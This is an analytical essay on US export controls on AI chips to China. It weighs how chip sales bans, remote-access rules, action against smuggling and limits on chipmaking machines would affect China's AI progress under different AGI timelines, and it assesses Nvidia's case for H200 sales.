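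China has the opposite problem. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe how China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies use larger numbers of less efficient chips. Their chips are also becoming more efficient. Cunningham estimates that the Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy as a GB300 for each piece of text it generates, and a third as much as the 910C. But more electricity doesn't help a company that can't get enough chips of any kind.

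Talent doesn't seem to be what holds China back. Even Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, calls its researchers world-class.

Data looked like a more serious limit in early 2025. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were running short of good text, so larger pretraining runs would bring smaller gains. Caputo expected this to make rules that relied on controlling such runs, including chip controls, much less effective. AI kept improving by other means, as Caputo expected, but those also needed chips. In mathematics and coding, models now produce much of their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers, so compute can partly replace data. This works less well in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may take several months of laboratory work.

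Money is the strongest rival explanation for China's chip shortage. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that both export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese developers. He noted that Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, which is about four and a half times as much per year.

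If Chinese companies could buy any chip they wanted but had a quarter as much money as American companies, the United States would still have about four times as much compute. If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold, a fourfold gap would put China seven months behind, the same as the average lag Epoch AI measured. The elevenfold gap Anthropic expects under tighter controls would put it 12 months behind, and a 31-fold gap 17 months. On these figures, denying chips adds five to ten months to the lag China would have anyway. It would add more if Chinese companies spend little partly because they can't buy the chips they want, and less if they make up some of the difference by copying or by concentrating their compute better.

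### Whether a short timeline makes chips matter more

The premise that chips limit AI progress is stronger if AGI is coming soon, because China then has little time to find substitutes. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years to go from an empty shell to nearly full operation. A follower whose compute doesn't grow takes 20 to 25 months to make up for a tenfold shortage through better methods. Both would take too long if AGI is 18 months away.

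But China may already have the chips it needs. According to the Institute for Progress, developers have kept training leading models on each earlier generation of chips for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. The Hoppers that reached China in 2024 and 2025 could therefore remain useful until 2028 or 2029, whatever Congress decides about new sales.

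How useful an existing stock of chips remains depends on how fast leading developers' compute needs grow. If those needs double every seven months, as compute at the largest sites has, the compute that is enough for a leading developer today will be about 30 per cent of what it needs in December 2027, 9 per cent in December 2028 and 3 per cent in December 2029. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 should therefore worry that China already has much of the compute it needs. If AGI arrives in 2029 instead, nearly all the chips that will matter have yet to be made, so denying them to China could make a much larger difference.

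This calculation would overstate the need for new chips if AGI required no more compute than developers use now. Better methods would then let Chinese companies reach AGI on the chips they have. They still couldn't run as many AI workers as American companies, because the same methods would also let each American chip do more.

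## How long each control takes to work

Most controls on AI chips affect only the chips China gets in the future. If Washington banned every chip sale to China tomorrow, Chinese developers would keep the chips they already have and fall behind only gradually, as the chips they had planned to buy failed to arrive. AGI might be developed before the ban had much effect.

The faster sales of AI chips grow, the smaller the share of total computing power that older chips supply. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady and no chips wear out, chips sold in the past year supply 60 per cent of all computing power (1 − 1/2.5). The table applies this to a country whose stock of chips grew as fast as the world's until its foreign supplies stopped, and shows its computing power as a share of what it would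 have had if they had continued.

| Time since supplies stopped | Nothing replaces the missing chips | Smugglers and local factories replace half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 82% |
| 1 year | 40% | 70% |
| 2 years | 16% | 58% |

China would lose more than half its compute within a year under a complete ban, but a leaky ban would not have that effect even after two years.

### Chip sales

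A ban on chip sales takes about as long to weaken Chinese AI as the blocked chips would have taken to improve it. One supporter estimates that a buyer needs six to 12 months to obtain and install a large order of chips, and that a developer needs another six to 18 months to build a model with them. On that estimate, a ban that began in January 2027 would first weaken Chinese models between January 2028 and the middle of 2029. It would affect inference sooner, because a company can use new chips to answer queries as soon as they are running.

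Allowing sales takes just as long to have an effect. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, a category that includes Nvidia's H200. An H200 that reaches a Chinese buyer this month may not contribute to a new model until 2028. Each month of licensed sales also adds to the stock of chips that China could keep using after a future ban.

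### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies can lose rented chips much faster, because the chips are outside China and belong to someone else. Until last month, the companies could legally rent many chips that they were barred from buying. The Commerce Department concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. That position remained in place for four years after the chip controls of October 2022.

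The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, limits remote access to advanced chips. Sellers now need a licence to ship these chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company.

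"Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. That is enough to run a modest AI service but far from enough to train a leading model. Meituan used more than 50,000 chips, though weaker ones, for LongCat 2.0. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting chips among them.

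Unusually for an export control, the rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which matter less to an operator that doesn't plan to buy more American chips.

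The rule's effect will depend on the officials who apply it, because they will review licence applications case by case and could approve many of them. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Chips that rank videos could train a language model at other times, so officials will have to find out what a Chinese customer does with its chips as well as how many it rents.

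Nobody knows how much compute the rule could take away. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Cloud providers don't publish the figure and, as far as the author knows, don't give it to the US government. At the low end, closing this route would matter about as much as stopping all smuggling up to the end of 2025. At the high end, Chinese developers would have been renting several times as much compute as they had at home.

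The first effects came within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans.

The best evidence about the effect on models comes from unnamed people familiar with two Chinese developers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would lose at least six months of progress each year.

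Moonshot may be unusually exposed. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, accused the company in July of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

The other developer, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. Better American safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and one source told The Business Times that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on a smaller, older model. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. If that is right, a developer that loses compute can make up for part of the loss with better methods, and the delay to its flagship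 model makes the harm look greater than it is.

### Enforcement against smuggling

Smuggling expanded within months, but the government took years to respond. Gregory Allen told a House committee in written testimony that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. By early 2024, according to Allen's industry sources, large operations were moving H100s into China. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

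Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China span wide ranges but have risen. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total up to the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

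Trade records support the claim that the flow was large. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

If both medians are about right, more than three quarters of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025, though the comparison is rough because CNAS counted chips and Epoch AI counted their performance. In that case, effective enforcement a year earlier would have prevented most of the smuggling. Effective enforcement from now on will reduce new deliveries but won't disable the chips already in China.

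Investigations can drag on. US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had supplied American compute to Chinese customers. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, and officials stalled for months on adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, the government's list of foreign firms that need a licence to receive US goods. The department listed Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms on 23 November 2026, after the press exposed the affair.

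Part of the November rule should make enforcement quicker by requiring licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. The government can then examine a suspicious order before the chips leave. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter limits on their own chip supply.

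### Chipmaking machines

Controls on chipmaking machines take the longest to work, because a chip factory that loses access to new machines can keep using its old ones. China has been unable to buy ASML's most advanced machines since 2019, and the effect on its AI chips was apparent by about 2023. New factories are also slow to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and took nearly five years to start production there.

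A new restriction on machines would therefore take perhaps three or four years to reduce China's output of AI chips, and another year or two to affect its models. Controls on chip-design software and on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips, would probably work faster than that but more slowly than a ban on finished chips. A ban on servicing could also work faster, since machines need spare parts and skilled repairs. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing as well as sales, but how soon the servicing restrictions had an effect would depend on how well Chinese engineers could maintain the machines themselves.

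| Control | What it leaves running | Time from rule to weaker Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Chips inside China, and those that Chinese companies use in the United States | A few months to a year |
| Chip sales | Every chip already delivered | 1 to 2.5 years, but less for inference |
| Enforcement against smuggling | Every chip already smuggled | The same, plus the time it takes to catch the smugglers |
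| Chipmaking machines | Every machine already installed | About 5 years |

### Whether denial is always too early or too late

In a 2025 online debate about these delays, a critic of chip policy argued that it comes too late if AGI is near and hardly matters if AGI is far off. On a short timeline, the critic said, companies have already decided where the chips will be, since new factories and power stations take most of a decade to make a difference. On a long timeline, AI spreads everywhere before any country gains a decisive lead from it, and the countries that use it best benefit most. The critic also compared a ban to a tax because it makes chips more expensive for Chinese buyers but doesn't keep them out for good.

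One supporter of controls replied that the argument leaves out the years in between. China probably can't catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so controls could matter for AGI at any date up to then. The supporter did not think controls had to be perfect, because a large advantage in compute lets a country run more AI agents than a rival with equally good models. The supporter also denied that AI use and chip ownership are separate questions, because a country without enough chips can't run much AI.

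Another supporter gave the estimates that a ban on chip sales affects models after a year or two and that controls on machines take five years. On those figures, a ban on chip sales in 2025 would have affected Chinese models by about 2027, and new controls on machines in the same year would have affected them by about 2030.

The critic accepted both estimates and conceded that controls on chip exports would probably matter, and that rented chips are a poorer substitute for owned ones than the original argument had assumed. A Chinese developer that rents can't design the data centre to suit its work, and Washington can cut off its access. But the critic did not change position on machines, arguing that someone who expects AGI in 2029 or 2030 gains nothing from a control that starts to work in 2030.

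The objection that controls work too slowly therefore rules out new controls on chipmaking machines for anyone with a short timeline, but it rules out a ban on chip sales only for someone who expects AGI within about a year. The critic's other concern about very short timelines doesn't depend on these delays. If the main danger is losing control of AI, a fight over hardware could damage the cooperation needed to prevent it.

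### Enough chips now, too few later

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that a country's total compute matters less than whether one developer can get enough of it to match the leader. China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. About 2.7 million of China's were weaker chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million were Huawei's. Leading American training runs were then using about 100,000 chips. Harithas thought one Chinese developer could match those runs if the Chinese government pooled enough of the country's chips, and might keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips and beyond.

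Harithas expected a single model to need millions of chips by 2030, and China could then no longer get by on a mixture of smuggled, weakened and home-made chips. Export controls would therefore do little at first and much more later. On this argument, China already has the chips it needs if AGI arrives very soon, which goes against the usual inference that the case for denial is stronger the sooner AGI arrives.

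The argument is right about training but weaker on other uses of compute. Training runs may take only a fifth of a developer's compute, and pooling chips doesn't add more for experiments or AI agents. Harithas's count also overstates China's compute by treating weak chips as equal to strong ones, though leaving out smuggled chips has the opposite effect.

The limit may also come well before 2030. Colossus 2 already has the computing power of more than a million H100s. If the largest site keeps doubling in size every seven months, it will pass two million in mid-2027 and four million around the start of 2028. China's smuggled Nvidia chips and Huawei's 910Cs come to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a single American site could have more compute than all of those combined by spring 2027. China will add chips in the meantime, but this suggests that concentration could keep a Chinese developer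 level for one more year rather than four.

### Three dates for AGI

To illustrate the effect of the delays, suppose that Washington adopts every control on 1 January 2027, enforces them well and keeps them in place, and that Chinese buyers take nine months to obtain and install chips.

If AGI arrives in mid-2027, the ban on sales has no effect, because China is still installing chips it bought in 2026. Restrictions on machines have no effect either. Chinese developers lose their rented chips in February, four or five months before AGI arrives. A developer that slowed to half speed for those months, as Moonshot expects to, would lose about two months of progress.

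If AGI arrives in mid-2029, China will have missed 21 months of chip deliveries. If it replaces none of them, it will have about 20 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. If it replaces half, it will have about 60 per cent. Assuming again that methods improve threefold and compute grows fourfold a year, the shortage adds about eight months to China's lag if it replaces none and two to three months if it replaces half. The best Chinese models might lag by less, because developers would have started work on them up to 18 months earlier, when China had missed fewer deliveries. But the full shortage would limit how many AI agents China could run.

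If AGI arrives in mid-2035, hardly any chips sold in 2027 will still matter. The Institute for Progress found that developers have used each generation of chips for leading models for only about four years. The chips that matter will be those China can make or buy in the early 2030s, and by then restrictions on chipmaking machines will have had time to reduce how many it can make. A ban on chip sales could still help if China's own chips were worse or scarcer, but Washington could wait until about 2031 to decide on one. It can't wait that long to decide on machines, because a machine sold in 2027 may still be making chips in 2035.

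| Control adopted in January 2027 | AGI in mid-2027 | AGI in mid-2029 | AGI in mid-2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Small effect | Large effect | Depends on whether China still rents |
| Chip sales and smuggling | Almost none | Large effect | Depends on China's own chips |
| Chipmaking machines | None | Almost none | Large effect, unless China has replaced the machines |

In this example, a ban on chip sales is most useful if AGI arrives between roughly 2028 and the early 2030s. Before then, China is still using chips it already has. Much later, its own factories may have replaced the chips the ban withholds.

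The years in which the ban is most useful depend on when it starts. In 2025, Anthropic expected that powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and argued that export controls would give the most leverage only if the government applied them immediately. That was sound advice at the time, because a ban in early 2025 would have begun to affect Chinese models in 2026 or 2027. If AGI is expected in 2027, the same advice given in December 2026 supports cutting off rented chips but little else.

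### What strict enforcement could achieve by 2030

Rhodium Group has estimated how two possible US policies would change the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

Under strict enforcement, Washington restricts remote access, stops the smuggling and ends the H200 licences, which makes the gap in 2027 12-fold instead of sixfold. The gap in 2030 depends mostly on how well China expands its own chip production. It grows to 17-fold if the expansion goes badly and shrinks to fivefold if it goes well.

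Under a transactional policy, President Trump trades access to chips for other things he wants from China. Chinese firms may rent American compute, but only through the big US cloud companies. The gap peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls by 2030 to five times if China's chip production disappoints, or three times if it succeeds. The policy also requires Washington to prevent smuggling and unregulated renting, since Chinese firms have little reason to rent through supervised channels if they can get the same chips without supervision.

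Ending new deliveries could by itself double the gap within a year, but only if China replaced few of the missing chips. If it replaced half of them, the gap after a year would be about 1.4 times what it would otherwise have been. The doubling in 2027 therefore probably also depends on cutting off China's access to rented chips. That part of the estimate is uncertain because estimates of how much China rents differ by a factor of 13.

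The gaps also sound more dramatic than the delays they imply. The table converts them into months, assuming, as before, that each year methods improve threefold and compute grows fourfold.

| | Transactional policy | Strict enforcement | Extra delay for China from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times, or 9 months behind | 12 times, or 12 months | 3 months |
| 2030, if China's chip production disappoints | 5 times, or 8 months | 17 times, or 14 months | 6 months |
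| 2030, if it succeeds | 5 times for strict enforcement and 3 times for the transactional policy: 5 months | 8 months | 3 months |

A three-month delay is a modest gain unless American research is running at several times its normal speed when the delay takes effect. If China's chip production disappoints, strict enforcement helps most in 2030, so the case for it is again stronger if AGI arrives neither very soon nor very late.

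Under the transactional policy, Washington can withdraw rented chips within weeks, whereas a chip sold to a Chinese company stays in China. The size of the gap doesn't reflect this advantage. Someone who is unsure when AGI will arrive might therefore prefer renting to selling, so that Washington can cut off access when AI research speeds up sharply. But it would be hard to recognise the speed-up in time, and a Chinese developer would keep any model it had already trained.

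Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably follow neither policy consistently, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence in the White House. China would then continue to replace American chips as though the controls were strict, but enough chips would still get through to keep its developers close behind.

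## What selling more chips would gain, and when

Some of the people behind Washington's looser policy believe that legal chip sales to China make the United States stronger. They include Jensen Huang of Nvidia; David Sacks, who was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency when Trump approved the H200; and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI. They argue that the winner of the AI race will be the country whose chips, models and applications the rest of the world uses. Krishnan said "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

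### The case for selling

Huang gave the fullest version of this argument in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He describes AI as an industry with five layers, from energy at the bottom to applications at the top, and wants American companies to win in every layer. He objects that chip controls make the chip layer give up a whole market to benefit the companies that build models. Nvidia might compete in China and lose, but he sees no reason to concede the world's second-largest computing market in advance.

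Supporters expect four benefits from competing there:

- Revenue: Nvidia can spend what it earns in China on designing better chips.
- Developers: engineers who learn CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, will want to keep using those chips. Huang says half the world's AI developers are in China.
- Standards: if the AI models that spread around the world run best on American chips, buyers in India or Africa will choose those chips too.
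- Leverage: a country that depends on American chips has something to lose if Washington cuts it off.

Ron Wright, who co-founded a coalition of AI businesses, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that a short restriction can cause a long loss of market share. Once governments and developers have built on one country's technology, a rival finds it hard to displace.

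None of these people wants to sell China everything. Huang told senators in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. In Hewitt's (2025) interview, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, held a week after the H200 decision, Sacks said he would sell China only "lagging" chips. He also expects such sales to take revenue from Huawei, but that claim about China's chip industry needs its own evidence.

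### The H20 and H200 sales

Within six months in 2025, the US and Chinese governments both obstructed sales of the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within the US limits of 2023. The US government restricted it in April, then allowed it again that summer in return for a share of the revenue (15 per cent, according to TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn*, 2025). By mid-September, Axios reported, Beijing had told China's technology giants to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

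The H200 is much more powerful. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that Washington would refuse licences for it with a case-by-case review. The main terms are these:

- Nvidia may sell China at most half as many of the chips as it sells to American customers.
- Nvidia must certify that the United States has enough of the chips, and that making more for China will not divert factory capacity.
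- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The US government collects 25 per cent of the price.

The testing requirement makes the payment possible. TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan, but Washington still presumes it will deny licences for chips shipped to China from outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips therefore pass through the United States and incur a 25 per cent tariff, which applies to imported chips that are not for American use, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Brookings notes that some commentators regard the tariff as an illegal licence fee.

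Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each had a licence for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that deliveries so far were "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August, eight months after Trump's decision, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

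By then Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. Chinese officials had told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese companies clearly wanted them, since an unofficial seller could ask more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

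Nvidia then stopped deliveries. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to ship more. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not say why or for how long. The US licensing policy was still in force in early December, but Nvidia had announced no new shipments.

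The two reports are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 sells for. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales, or the figure for Hong Kong is too high.

If Beijing did allow in 600,000 H200s, they would add about a third to the compute from China's smuggled Nvidia chips and Huawei's 910Cs, which together equal roughly 1.7 million H100s. If methods improve threefold and compute grows fourfold each year, a third more compute would shorten China's lag by about six weeks, or less if China's other chips are included in the total. This would be a modest loss for the United States unless research is moving much faster than normal.

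### Revenue, and whether sales to China are extra

Nvidia gets paid within months of an order, so it can earn revenue from China on almost any AGI timeline, but so far it has earned little. Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported total third-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. Licensed sales to China were about 2 per cent of that revenue. The US government's cut reduces the gain further. Axios pointed out during the H20 episode that the White House was taking cash from American companies even though it wanted them to have more money to build faster.

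Nvidia probably doesn't lack money for research. Patel asked Huang why the company doesn't develop several very different chip designs at once. Huang replied that it could, but that it had no better idea than its current design. He said he would spend more on that design if he had more money. New designs also take time. Hopper and Blackwell came three years apart, by his account, so extra research money in 2027 might not produce a better chip until about 2030.

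While chips are scarce, a sale to China may bring in no extra revenue, because an American customer would have bought the chip or another made with the same capacity. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and both need the same scarce kind of memory. The H200 rule is meant to prevent this substitution, but it relies on the seller's certificate. Outsiders can't easily check what a factory would have made instead, since that depends on orders that only Nvidia and its suppliers can see.

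Huang's best reply is that energy limits American AI. If an American company has no electricity for another chip, selling that chip to China takes nothing from the company. Whether this is true could vary between buyers and change within months as new power stations open.

Whether chips sold to China are extra or come out of the American supply matters less for the compute gap than people on both sides tend to assume. Suppose American companies are about to add 100 units of compute and Chinese companies ten, and Nvidia sells China five more. If these are extra, the ratio of new compute falls from 10 to 6.7 (100 ÷ 15). If they come out of the American supply, it falls to 6.3 (95 ÷ 15). The ratio falls in both cases mostly because China gains chips. But if the chips come out of the American supply, the United States narrows its lead and gains almost nothing, because Nvidia's revenue hardly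 rises. The chips in Hong Kong may be worse still, since nobody was using them.

Nvidia can also earn money in China without selling its better chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. These are only orders so far, and three million weak cards would still provide a good deal of compute. But the orders are worth almost 15 times the licensed Hopper sales, so a government that mainly cared about Nvidia's revenue could get much of it while keeping the H200 out of China.

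### Developers and standards

Huang compares CUDA to x86 and Arm, the designs that most computers and phones run on. A company that changes its computing system has to rewrite and retest its software. Sacks says that several hundred thousand Chinese AI developers would rather stay with Nvidia but will write software for Huawei if they have no choice.

Patel's counterexamples are Tesla and Apple. Both sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still came to dominate electric cars and smartphones. The leading American AI developers aren't locked in to one company's chips either. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work, which a rich developer can do and a small company in Africa probably can't. That seems right, but it means lock-in is weakest among the developers who build the most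 capable models.

Developers are also slow to switch chips, which weakens the case for selling if AGI is expected soon. Most Chinese models are still designed to run on Nvidia's chips, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, although DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun to optimise theirs for Chinese ones. More than four years of export controls have not ended this reliance on Nvidia, so another two may not either. Supporters of sales can reply that Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's CUDA software because they could still buy weakened chips, smuggle better ones and rent the rest, and that strict denial would drive them away faster.

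Any gain from setting technical standards would take longer to appear. Huang fears that Chinese developers will tune their models for Chinese chips and give the models away, and that other countries will then buy the chips that run those models best. He said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first. DeepSeek released V4, its model for Huawei's chips, the same month he said this. Nvidia's revenue still doubled over the year, but a year is too short to test his theory. Huang expects the harm to show "in a few years time", when the United States wants to export its technology and finds that others have set the standard.

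Washington's hope of setting AI standards by selling chips comes partly from the example of mobile networks, where Huawei equipped much of the world. Huang says that policies like chip denial drove American telecoms companies out of the world market. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that the comparison with 5G misunderstands how AI works, and that selling hardware does not create loyalty to software. A phone company that replaces its network has to send engineers to thousands of masts, but someone using an AI model over the internet may not notice when the provider changes chips.

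AGI would probably weaken lock-in to CUDA. The main obstacle to leaving CUDA is the labour of rewriting software, and AI that matched skilled programmers could do much of that work cheaply. So if AGI arrives in 2028, keeping developers on CUDA by selling chips in 2027 might be worth little to Nvidia by 2029. The argument for selling chips to keep developers on CUDA is strongest if AI improves slowly and programmers remain expensive for a long time.

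### Whether dependence gives leverage

Washington can use China's dependence on its chips only by threatening to withhold future deliveries, repairs and software updates. The chips already in China would keep working, so a cut-off would take effect slowly, perhaps too slowly in a crisis over AGI. Renting out chips instead of selling them would let Washington cut China off faster.

The H200 episode also shows that the United States can't make China dependent on American technology unless China agrees to buy it. Sacks told Hewitt that the United States wanted China to stay dependent on Nvidia's software, and in the same answer predicted that Beijing would probably refuse the chips for that reason, which it largely did. Saying publicly that the chips are meant to create dependence gives China a good reason to look elsewhere.

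Supporters of selling can blame Washington for this. It allowed sales of the H20, restricted them and allowed them again in a single year, and any Chinese official would have noticed how quickly the supply could stop. Steadier sales might have made China more dependent. But Washington would have had to go years without using that dependence as leverage, even in disputes where it badly wanted to, because each use would have pushed China to depend less on American chips.

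Dependence also gives the buyer some influence over the seller. While hundreds of thousands of H200s waited in Hong Kong, Beijing could have decided whether billions of dollars of business went ahead. A company in that position has reason to press its own government for looser rules, and Huang lobbied for months before Washington eased its policy on the H200. Any estimate of American leverage should subtract this influence, though it doesn't make the sales wrong.

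### Whether a Chinese model on American chips is an American win

Krishnan suggests measuring market share by counting tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process. But the same token can count towards either America's share or China's. If a company in Brazil runs a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud, the model is Chinese but the chips and cloud are American.

American market share depends greatly on whether one measures chips or models. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's essay, says that Chinese models' share of the tokens passing through OpenRouter rose from about 2 to about 61 per cent. OpenRouter lets developers choose among many models, and its users probably care more about price than do the big companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, the United States could be losing the market for models on this service while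 winning the market for the chips they run on.

Huang counts a Chinese model that runs best on American chips as good news, and it does benefit Nvidia and the US economy. But Patel asked about a Chinese model, trained on Nvidia's chips, that found the security flaws in American software first. Huang agreed that this would not be good and said, "So let's not let it happen". He proposed that American and Chinese researchers agree on what not to use AI for, and that the United States stay ahead. When Patel asked how American chips would prevent such attacks, Huang conceded that there was "no guarantee either way".

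Sacks wants market share because he fears that if the world uses Chinese technology, Chinese values will spread with it. But a model's answers depend on how its developer trained it, not on which company made the chip. By his reasoning, then, a Chinese model is a loss for the United States even when it runs on Nvidia hardware. At the Axios event where Krishnan spoke, Amodei objected that American chips help China build better models, which then compete with American ones. Selling more chips can therefore reduce the American share of the model market.

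### Which benefits arrive before AGI

Some of these benefits could arrive by 2028, and others would still be years away.

| Benefit | Time to arrive | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If AGI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Months | Nvidia gets the money, but few of the chips it pays for | The money can pay for several generations of chips |
| Developers' habits | Several years | Small, because the habit already exists and AI may soon make switching cheap | Large, if China still wants foreign chips |
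| Standards | Five years or more | Almost none | Potentially the largest benefit |
| Leverage | Months, if Beijing admits the chips | Some, but slow to use | Shrinks as China makes more of its own chips |

These estimates of how long habits and standards take to form are rough. But unless they are badly wrong, the case for selling chips to China if AGI is near rests on revenue and leverage, and the H200 has produced little of either.

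When Patel said the next few years would be critical, Huang replied that all the world's AI models should then be built on American technology during those years. His reply is best read as saying that customers are choosing their suppliers now and AGI will lock in those choices. If AI companies grow enormously after AGI, their early suppliers could grow with them. This is possible, but customers would have to stay locked in even when AI can rewrite their software for other chips. The early lead in chips would also have to matter more than the early lead in models, which selling the chips would reduce.

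Huang's other defence is stronger if AGI is coming soon. He says that China already has enough compute for the dangers people worry about, since today's models were largely trained on Hopper chips and Chinese factories can make comparable ones. If so, more American chips would do little harm. Patel answered that extra compute matters even if it crosses no threshold, because any amount lets a country train a somewhat better model or run more copies of it. Patel's argument is more convincing, since even Huang admits that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better.

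### Sales to other countries

Most of the benefits are available without selling to China. When a data centre in India or Brazil buys Nvidia chips, Nvidia earns revenue, engineers learn CUDA and American model companies gain a place to sell. Sacks and Michael Kratsios of the White House want to export complete systems of chips, models and software to allies and poorer countries before Huawei gets there, according to a summary in Spoken Goods' *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. Wright says Chinese cloud companies have committed about $84 billion to AI infrastructure through 2027 and often undercut American prices.

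For now, Huawei's chips seem less of a threat than this suggests, because the company has delayed selling them abroad while it meets demand at home. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how China is spreading its technology mostly through cheap models that anyone can download, and these can run on American chips. Anthropic warns that selling chips to China could even hurt American sales elsewhere by freeing Huawei's chips for export.

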